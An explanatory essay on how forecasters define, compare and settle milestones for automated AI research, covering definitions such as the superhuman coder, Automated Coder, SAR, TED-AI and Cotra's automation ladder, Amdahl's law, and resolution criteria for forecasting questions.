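# Defining and dating milestones in automated AI research

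## What the forecasts are about

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of making better AI systems. Several groups publish dates for its arrival. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which presents the findings of a July 2025 workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revises its dates every few months. Each date is for a milestone, a stated level of AI capability or effect whose arrival someone tries to forecast.

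### From an idea to a trained model

AI research covers all the work of making better AI models, from ideas and code to experiments and training. The usual breakdown comes from *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which drew on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Their answers fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) keeps roughly the first four.

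For example, suppose a team wants to reduce the cost of training a model. The team first chooses a direction, deciding that a change to the network's internal layout looks more promising than the alternatives. It then designs an experiment, choosing a set of small models, half with the change and half without, the data to train them on, and a test to compare them. Next, it writes and debugs the code, runs the experiment across many machines, and watches for crashes. The team must then judge whether the change helped or the difference was noise, and whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one. It uses the answer to choose the next experiment and repeats the process.

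Changes that prove effective go into the final model. Its first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

Where to end the chain is partly a choice. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips to the extent that it improves AI, while Owen excludes chip design.

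AI companies tend to divide this work between research scientists, who choose and interpret experiments, and research engineers, who build and run them. In 2024 all eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the next five years to centre on the engineers' implementation work, such as coding and debugging. They thought forming hypotheses and interpreting results would take longer to automate because both need deep reasoning in new situations. They differed widely on how far automation would go. Two expected AI agents to carry out whole experiments from a written description within five years, while one called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

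The first part of that expectation has held up. Chan and colleagues cite a company figure that AI was generating half of Google's new code by 2026. The second part seems to be holding up less well. Chan and colleagues also describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. This is part of what researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentions preliminary results that put Anthropic's model Opus 5 level with expert humans in research taste, on tasks with checkable answers. But picking the better of two written ideas is a narrower skill than setting a research direction, and there is much less evidence on how well AI sets direction.

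### Why forecasters single this work out

If AI learns to do AI research, the next model may arrive sooner and may also be better at research. Most other automation doesn't affect the pace of AI development. If AI learns to read X-rays, for example, hospitals change but the next model doesn't arrive any sooner.

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the present-day version described by Chan and colleagues, AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. A company could run many copies of an automated researcher at once, around the clock, for as long as it had the chips. Chan and colleagues say that a shortage of computing power for experiments and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could slow this process, but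 they still think at least some speed-up is plausible.

Experts disagree about how much automation would speed up AI research. Some participants in the 2025 workshop expected the speed-up to compound, with AI first adding perhaps 20% to researchers' productivity, then taking over more of the work and multiplying productivity by 10, 100 and eventually 1,000. Toner and colleagues also describe three other possibilities. Automation might advance while each improvement contributes too little to the next, so that capabilities level off early. Some tasks might resist automation, and the speed at which people can do them would limit overall progress. Or the work itself might keep growing, because progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. Workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosive speed-up is possible and deserves preparation now, but there was very little agreement on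 how likely it is.

Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters.

In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI development, though a doubled pace is far from an explosion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took these estimates as grounds for much earlier dates.

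Even less extreme versions of automated AI research would matter. Retraining workers or writing sensible law takes years, and faster progress leaves less time for either. People at AI companies will also find the research harder to understand and check as they do less of it themselves.

### What a date in a forecast means

A forecaster's view of a milestone is a probability distribution: a spread of chances over all the dates on which the event might happen, usually with something left over for "never". The year that reaches the newspapers is a summary of that spread, and there is more than one way to make the summary. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date before which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. An ordinary average might seem the natural choice, but as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, it has no defined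 value once the forecaster allows any chance that the event never comes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI with the full range of human abilities.)

The mode and median can be years apart because these distributions are skewed. A future event cannot happen before today but could happen very late, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and declines gradually over decades.

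Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. A reader who took "2030" to mean "between 2029 and 2031" would badly misread him. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the likeliest term would miss about two-thirds of the probability.

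Press reports have compared forecast dates that measure different things. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, when his median for AGI was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. Some months later, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed its date back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the articles had compared an old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved, to the end of 2030, but the newspapers' comparison could not show how far. The group adds that it has never been able to predict a specific year confidently.

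Forecasters also revise their medians as evidence comes in, in both directions and sometimes quickly. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 during the first three months of 2026.

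A single event arriving after a forecaster's median date proves little, because even a forecaster with perfect judgement should see about half of all events arrive after the median. A forecast may also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed the companies down, the event would arrive late, but the forecast would not be wrong for that reason.

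### Compute, efficiency and their product

Forecasters who work from trends need something to measure on the way to the milestone, and many start with a model's inputs, such as compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run AI, counted in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Bengio and colleagues, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

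Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs half as much compute for the same performance, efficiency has doubled. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Estimates for language models put the efficiency gain at about threefold a year, but the data are too limited to rule out anything between twofold and sixfold.

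Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

10<sup>26</sup> operations × algorithms 3 times as efficient as last year's = 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at last year's efficiency.

One factor grows fivefold a year and the other threefold, so their product grows about fifteenfold a year, a little more than an order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Uncertainty about efficiency alone widens that estimate to between tenfold and thirtyfold.

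Splitting the product in two also helps locate the feedback loop. An AI system that finds a better training method raises efficiency as soon as its company uses that method to train the next model. Increasing the supply of chips is slower because a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. Most arguments about self-accelerating AI research are therefore about efficiency.

A weakness of the definition is that it depends on how capability is measured, because efficiency compares the compute that two methods need to reach equal capability. Some companies use training loss, a model's error on the data it learns from. The AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Different measures can give different figures for effective compute from the same pair of models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this and adds that treating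 training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Developers now get large gains from letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't capture those gains.

### Why most of the work is not most of the speed-up

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If a research project lasts 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the rest still takes ten days. The project then goes ten times faster, and making the AI better at its part can't speed it up any further.

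In general, let *f* be the automated fraction, the share of the work that AI can do without people, and let *S* be how many times faster the AI does it. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to scientific work in this form:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

When automated tasks take almost no time, *S* is huge, *f*/*S* drops out, and what remains is the upper limit:

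speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

| Automated fraction | Speed-up if AI does its part 10 times faster | Upper limit, if its part takes almost no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit on the speedup by another factor of ten, as much as going from nothing to 90%. When only a small fraction of the work is automated, the speedup is small. Suppose that writing code takes a third of researchers' time at a company. If AI writes half of the code instantly, it automates one sixth of their work, and their research goes only 20% faster.

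The fraction has to be a share of working time, because automating nine tasks out of ten does little if the tenth fills most of the week. Used this way, the law describes uplift, which is how many times more productive people are with AI than without it. The pace of progress, meaning how fast models improve compared with an earlier period, may rise by less than uplift, because researchers also have to wait for chips to run experiments.

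People on both sides of the timelines debate accept the arithmetic but disagree about what it implies. Steve Newman's post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* takes the sceptical side. Those who expect an explosion reply that the automated fraction will grow, because early gains will speed up work on the harder tasks, which will soon be automated too. Whether this happens depends on what the harder tasks are like. Toner and colleagues observe that AI may be first taking over the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, in which case quick progress on them is weak evidence about the rest.

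"AI does most AI research tasks" and "AI has transformed the pace of AI progress" are different events, and years could separate them. Two forecasters might agree about every trend and still give different dates because one is forecasting the first event and the other the second. How precisely can we define such an event, and how closely can we then date it?

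## Choosing what "automated AI research" means

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a 2023 survey of AI academics produced two median dates for human-level AI: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully take over every occupation. The dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job.

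Definitions also matter to people who expect the event soon. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that a different definition can easily double or triple the median time remaining in a forecast of a few years. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI because people mean different things by it, and forecasts several narrower milestones instead.

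### The two research milestones in *AI 2027*

The forecasts published with the *AI 2027* scenario begin with coding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would, on average, finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured from the start of a task to its completion, including any failed attempts. The agents must also handle coding in any field where the company's researchers have expertise.

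Coding includes implementing an experiment but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth running. A superhuman coder therefore needs no research taste, although Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much taste as the median researcher at a leading company.

Thirty times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, would supply 900 times the coding labour of a staff in which every engineer is as good as the best one, but research results would grow much less. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold but progress in AI software only fivefold, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

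The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is an AI that can do all the work of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies. Coding is part of research, so the superhuman coder must arrive before the superhuman researcher or at the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the chance that they arrive together at 15%, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI.

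Even these numerical definitions differ in which staff they count. Lifland and Jurkovic set the required number of agents as a multiple of the company's research engineers, while Kokotajlo and Lifland use a multiple of its researchers. For a company with 500 researchers, 200 of them engineers, the superhuman coder needs 6,000 agents under the first definition and 15,000 under the second.

### How the definitions changed

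In December 2025 the AI Futures Project made the Automated Coder (AC) its main coding milestone. An AI is an AC if a present-day AI company could replace all its human coders with the AI, give it 5% of the company's compute, and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

The AC definition drops both factors of 30. On the same share of compute, the AI now has to match the output of the company's actual staff, rather than 900 times the labour of an all-star staff. A 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder and a 2026 forecast for the AC therefore refer to different events, and the change in definition alone would make the forecast date earlier.

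The group revised the superhuman researcher at the same time and now calls the revised version SAR. It again dropped the factors of 30, and it separated research taste from coding. A SAR must qualify as an AC and must also, using 1% of the company's compute, show as much research taste as a human staff who are all as skilled as the top researcher. The AC's compute budget is larger because companies now use more human labour for coding than for choosing experiments.

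During 2026 the group began to describe both milestones as choices a company might face. For the AC, the company chooses between losing its software engineers and losing its coding AI. For SAR, Lifland and colleagues imagine a company choosing between a research staff made up only of AI and one made up of the world's best human researchers, working without AI. SAR is roughly the point at which the company would prefer the AI staff. This wording raises the human standard from one company's top researcher to the world's best. It also compares whole teams, whereas the December version compared taste, so an AI team with only moderate taste could win on numbers and speed.

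Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) covers more than AI research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives an early definition of it as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. The short definition from Kokotajlo and colleagues keeps the comparison with top experts but omits the limits on speed and cost.

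In the AI Futures Project's model, an AI qualifies as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI compute.

A test based on the share of remote jobs an AI can do may not show whether it matches the best experts. Few remote workers are the best in the world at anything, so an AI could take over 95% of remote jobs and still do worse than the leading chemists and mathematicians in the other 5%. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also suggests that the test may be weaker than intended. The post's own version adds the requirement that an employer would prefer the AI to the top human expert in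 any reasonably important research field, excluding physical work.

### Removing the people

Under Cotra's definition, which doesn't compare skills, AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress, as measured by relevant benchmarks, would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the figure "a pretty arbitrary threshold" and places it on a scale with three other levels.

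The lowest milestone is adequacy, the point at which AI can make any progress at all without people. No major sector of the economy has reached it. Farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but these machines would stand still without people to do farm work. AI research could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, even though people may still be much better at important parts of the work. The highest level is supremacy, where progress would speed up if the people left. Chess has already reached this level, because giving an AI a human partner adds cost without winning more games.

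Cotra applies the ladder to both AI research and AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. That gives the six milestones in her title. Only the research milestones concern automated AI research in the usual sense.

It is tempting to think that if removing people would cost 30% of progress, removing AI must cost the other 70%. A little algebra shows why this is wrong. Let *T* be the pace of progress with people and AI together, *A* the pace with AI alone, and *H* the pace with people alone. Then:

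loss from removing people = 1 − *A*/*T*

loss from removing AI = 1 − *H*/*T*

The losses add up to 100% only when *A* + *H* = *T*, as they would if people and AI worked separately and pooled their results. Usually each makes the other more productive, so the losses add up to more than 100%. Cotra guesses that giving up farm machinery would cut yields by well over 90%, while removing the farmers would cut them by 100%, for a total of more than 190%. The total can also be less than 100%. If AI alone and people alone could each keep up 90% of the pace, each loss would be 10%, for a total of 20%.

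The same letters put the ladder in one line each:

- Adequacy: *A* is greater than zero.
- Parity: *A* is greater than *H*.
- Cotra's full automation: *A* is greater than 75% of *T*.
- Supremacy: *A* is greater than *T*.

In these terms, the AC is close to parity for coding alone, and the November 2026 version of SAR is parity against a stronger human team. Cotra describes her 25% rule as somewhat beyond parity, which is true as long as losing the AI would slow the company's research by at least a quarter. If AI alone reached 80% of the normal pace and people alone reached 90%, the company would pass the 25% rule without having reached parity.

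### Counting tasks

A forecaster can also assume the staff stay and measure how much of the work AI can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, does this, with an automated fraction of 99% as its milestone. The model assumes that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, so full automation would have no date.

Kwa uses the limiting form of Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − *f*), to convert the fraction *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do into uplift. He guessed that this fraction was between a quarter and a half in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2 times.

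A count of tasks depends on how someone divides up the work. The research group Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Suppose a forecaster weighted sixty of these tasks equally and found that AI could do all but one. The automated fraction would be 98.3%, just short of Kwa's 99% milestone. On any list of fewer than a hundred equally weighted tasks, reaching 99% requires automating every task. Weighting tasks by working time avoids this problem, but it requires measuring that time, which people will spend differently as AI takes over parts of their work.

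### Five choices in every definition

All these definitions set the same five things, sometimes implicitly: which tasks count, which people set the standard, how much the AI may cost, what the alternative to using it is, and how large the difference must be.

| Milestone | Tasks | Human standard | Cost limit | Alternative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, 2025 | Coding for AI research | Company's best engineer | 5% of compute | Human engineers | 30 times the number, 30 times the speed |
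| Superhuman AI researcher, 2025 | All AI research | Best human researcher | 5% of compute | Human researchers | 30 times the number, 30 times the speed |
| AC | Coding | Company's own coders | 5% of compute | Coders without AI | Equal output |
| SAR, December 2025 | Coding and research taste | Company's top researcher, for taste | 5% of compute for coding, 1% for taste | Researchers without AI | Equal taste, plus AC |
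| SAR, November 2026 | All AI research | World's best researchers | What the company can afford | That team without AI | Company prefers the AI |
| TED-AI, jobs test | Remote work | People in those jobs | Half of US AI compute for any tenth of the jobs | Human workers | 95% of jobs |
| Parity | AI research | Technical staff | What the company can afford | Staff without AI | AI alone is faster |
| Cotra's full automation | AI research | Technical staff | What the company can afford | Staff with AI | Less than 25% slower |
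| Kwa's milestone | AI research | None named | None | None | 99% of tasks |

The choice of tasks has caused the most confusion. Steve Newman, who made the sceptical argument from Amdahl's law, complained that the breadth of "superhuman coder" and "superhuman AI researcher" was unclear, and said he had probably not kept to one meaning himself. Besides running experiments, the people who develop better models maintain the training software, collect and clean data, test for safety, design products, and buy chips and electricity. "AI researcher" sounds like a specialist in only the experiments.

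One reply to Newman was that each milestone refers to the weakest skill that could slow the work down, so an AI that codes brilliantly but cannot keep a large training run going is not a superhuman coder. One of the scenario's authors broadly agreed, but said that the AI could be slightly worse than people at a few activities. It would still have to do the whole job 30 times as fast, and a serious weakness anywhere would make that impossible.

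The reply makes the milestones demanding, since excelling only at AI's best skills isn't enough to reach them. It doesn't settle which skills are necessary. Newman asked whether an AI researcher would have to write superb fiction to improve the next model's fiction. The answer was that it probably wouldn't, since human researchers manage without that skill. That seems right for fiction, but each doubtful skill needs a separate argument, and forecasters who reach different conclusions about which skills are necessary will be forecasting different events.

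The phrase "virtually all" in the short definition of TED-AI raises a similar difficulty. A reader told the AI Futures Project that the definition was useless without defining "virtually", and compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" as fast as light, where 99% is much harder than 98%. The jobs test gives a number, but it measures something slightly different.

A definition that compares AI with a baseline needs to fix the date of the AI tools available in that baseline. Otherwise, experts in 2028 might pass most of their work to AI, and comparing AI with them would mean comparing it with itself. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore allows its experts only the AI systems available by January 2023. Redwood Research restates parity with an even older baseline, as the point at which a company would be better off firing everyone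 in AI research than going back to the AI of 2020.

A commenter on the *Breakdown* post pointed out a problem with using a fixed date. Companies now train models partly on data that other models generate or grade. Without those other models, the training method might not work at all, in which case even a fairly old model would seem to have more than doubled the researchers' productivity. The reply was to count only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, though the post's author conceded that this makes the definition less precise.

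Cost limits exclude AI that can do the work only at absurd expense, but the AI itself can change prices. The *Breakdown* post at first required TED-AI to cost half as much as human experts. Its author then noticed that once AI outperformed experts, their wages would fall and compute would become more expensive until employers hardly cared which they hired. AI that outperformed experts could therefore fail the test. One remedy is to use what wages and compute prices would have been if earlier trends had continued. Another is to set the limit as a share of the company's compute, as the AI Futures Project does with 5%, although the same share of a larger supply runs more agents.

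Thresholds look like the most arbitrary choice, but they may matter less than the others. Redwood Research reserves "full automation" for a slowdown of about 5%, a much stricter rule than Cotra's. Yet its post gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps 26% for full automation. If AI improves quickly once it does most of the research, it will pass several thresholds in a short time. Changing the tasks, for instance from coding to all remote work, can delay the milestone much more.

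### One company under twelve definitions

An imaginary company shows how far the definitions can disagree. Every number here is invented.

The company has 500 technical staff, including 200 research engineers. It can run 1,000 AI agents on 5% of its compute. The agents can do every kind of coding its research needs, on average ten times as fast as its best engineer. Their research taste matches that of its median researcher.

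AI can do 95% of the company's research, measured by working time, as well as people can. It can also do the other 5%, but badly. Together, the staff and AI make 100 points of progress a month on the company's benchmarks. AI alone would make 80 and the staff alone 10. The world's best researchers, without AI, would make 25. Given three months to prepare, the AI could replace the workers in 70% of American remote jobs.

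| Definition | What it requires | What the company has | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, 2025 | 6,000 agents, 30 times as fast as the best engineer | 1,000 agents, 10 times as fast | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher, 2025 | The best researcher's skill, with the same two thirties | Median taste, too few agents, too slow | No |
| AC | AI coders match 200 human coders without AI | 1,000 faster agents that can do all the coding | Yes |
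| SAR, December 2025 | AC, plus the top researcher's taste | AC, but median taste | No |
| SAR, November 2026 | AI team preferable to the world's best without AI | 80 points against 25 | Yes |
| TED-AI, jobs test | 95% of remote jobs | 70% | No |
| Adequacy | Any progress without people | 80 points | Yes |
| Parity | AI alone beats people alone | 80 points against 10 | Yes |
| Cotra's full automation | Less than 25% slower without people | 20% slower | Yes |
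| Redwood Research's full automation | About 5% slower without people | 20% slower | No |
| Supremacy | Faster without people | 20% slower | No |
| Kwa's milestone | 99% of tasks | 95% | No |

The company meets five definitions and fails seven. Cotra would call its research fully automated, but Redwood Research would not. The company would make 20% less progress without the people and 90% less without the AI. These percentages again do not sum to 100%.

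The two versions of SAR give different results because the company runs many AI agents with ordinary taste. A thousand fast agents with middling judgement can outpace a small group of brilliant people, so the comparison of teams favours the AI. In the December 2025 version, the number of agents doesn't affect the comparison of taste.

The company is four percentage points short of Kwa's 99% milestone, but by his formula it would need to raise its uplift from 20 times to 100 times to get there. A company can also reach 99% automation, the highest number in the table, before it reaches adequacy, the lowest of Cotra's milestones. Suppose that AI at another company can do 99% of the research perfectly and the last 1% not at all. That company has reached Kwa's milestone, but if it fired its staff, the last 1% would go undone, and if the other work depended on it, progress would stop.

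## Wording the milestone so that it can be settled

The imaginary company is easy to classify because the example includes every number. Outsiders don't have those numbers for a real AI company, so forecasters who made different predictions may also disagree about whether the milestone has been reached. To prevent this, they write resolution criteria, which are rules for settling a forecasting question. Good criteria specify what counts as reaching the milestone, when it must happen by, what evidence will be used, and who settles disputes.

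Some well-known forecasts have no criteria. The investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* and scores them a year later. In October 2026 he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, judging each on all its conditions rather than the easiest. His last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so there is nothing to score the prediction against. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, started from a definition: AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050.

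### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, can check the wording of a question with what *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) calls the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it with a single number, without first asking what it meant. If it fails, two experts who give different probabilities may just have understood the question differently.

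Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) calls the same check the clarity test. Howard's clairvoyant can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but, in his later teaching, has no judgement. So the clairvoyant can report that a model will solve 83 of 100 tasks in March 2029, but cannot decide whether 83 is "human-level".

The most familiar fault is a vague term, which leaves readers to choose the tasks and the human standard. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked the claim that current AI is already AGI, because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or the efficiency of learning new skills. It couldn't be settled under economic definitions without evidence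 of AI replacing workers. He did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so another assessor might reach different verdicts. But more evidence about the AI wouldn't bring these definitions into agreement, because they measure different things.

Another fault is to make the answer depend on facts that only companies know. Such a question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be useless, because the people who have to settle it can't see those facts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, suggests events that should make governments reconsider their plans. One is AI completing several-week software projects by itself, which outsiders can test once a company releases the model. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. "Substantially" is vague, and even with a precise definition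 only the companies could measure the share. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to publish such figures for fear of competitors and regulators, and think outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

The remaining fault is a hypothetical condition that nobody will ever test. Cotra's rule for full automation depends on what would happen if a company fired all its technical staff. If no company does, even the clairvoyant can't settle the question, because there will be no result to check. Prediction markets can take bets on conditional questions, but, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains, they have to refund everyone when the condition isn't met. Even a company that did fire its researchers would be weak evidence about the others, since it would probably do so only if its AI were unusually good.

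### Metaculus's two AGI questions

The forecasting website Metaculus has run a question about AGI since January 2020. In the original wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single AI system has to be able to do four things:

- Hold a text conversation well enough to win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people.
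- Score at least 90% on sentences whose pronouns take some common sense to understand, such as "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long".
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play.

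A bundle of specialised programs doesn't qualify. The system must also be able, for example, to explain its exam answers or describe its progress in the game. A credible statement from the developer is enough to settle the question, and the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on any dispute.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) repeats a count by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, of the tests that models had passed by February 2026. GPT-3 had passed the pronoun test, GPT-4 the exam and GPT-4.5 the conversation test, leaving only the Atari game. The question requires a single model to pass every test, and these are three different models. That is probably easy to fix, since newer models can usually do what older ones did.

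The limit on exam papers has aged worse. In 2020 it looked precise and was a sensible guard against memorised answers, but companies now train models on so much of the web that ten SAT papers is a tiny allowance, and only the developer can count how many were included. The conversation test has a different problem, because a judge can identify many commercial models as machines by asking for something their providers forbid, and a refusal has nothing to do with intelligence.

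Metaculus later renamed this milestone "weakly general AI" and opened a harder question about general AI. The harder question requires an AI to hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, use a robot to assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many fields, and solve programming problems. In late October 2025, according to the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the median forecasts were October 2027 for the weak version and June 2033 for the general one. A journalist could report either date as "the Metaculus date for AGI", although they are more than five years apart.

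Some people think that even the general question is too easy. The play-money Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% for "yes", though it had only seven traders. Its creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities, might meet Metaculus's criteria. The creator will settle the market by deciding whether the system that meets them feels like AGI, so the result depends on the kind of personal judgement that Metaculus wrote its criteria to avoid.

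Criteria that rely on a benchmark must also specify how to run it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software around the model, which lets it carry notes forward. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with a different adapter. If a forecasting question had asked only whether AI would reach 90% that month, both sides could have claimed to win.

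### A definition built from human tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To turn this into a score, the paper adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The adapted version has ten domains weighted at 10% each, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

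| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The definition comes with examples of tasks but no fixed test set. Anyone can try the tasks on a model by hand and add better ones as they appear. This makes it harder for companies to train for the test, but two assessors who choose different tasks may get different scores.

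Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. An AI that can't retain anything new from one session to the next loses only a tenth of the marks, so it could score 90% while lacking something that most people would consider essential to intelligence. This makes scores below 100% hard to interpret, since an AI at 90% might be a few small fixes from AGI or might be missing an ability that nobody knows how to build. The milestone itself is unaffected, because a zero in any domain keeps the total below 100%.

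The definition is a poor milestone for automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised professional skills and say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Most well-educated adults can't train a language model, so an AI could score 100% and still be no use as an AI researcher. An AI could also run a whole research programme but score below 100% because it had poor musical judgement, which counts towards the hearing score.

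### Einstein's theory and a world without people

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing an AI's scientific originality by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The *Free Press Journal* described the proposal in October 2026. The early cut-off is appealing because the answer isn't in the AI's training data but is known to examiners today.

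Anyone writing resolution criteria for this test would have several more decisions to make. "Derive" might mean producing the full equations or only the main idea. A prompt such as "find a theory in which gravity bends space and time" would give away much of the discovery. If the AI makes a thousand attempts and a physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has contributed knowledge from after 1911. Someone would also have to remove every later preface and footnote from the old books. There may be too little text from before 1911 to train a capable model, in which case the AI could fail for lack of training data rather than lack of originality.

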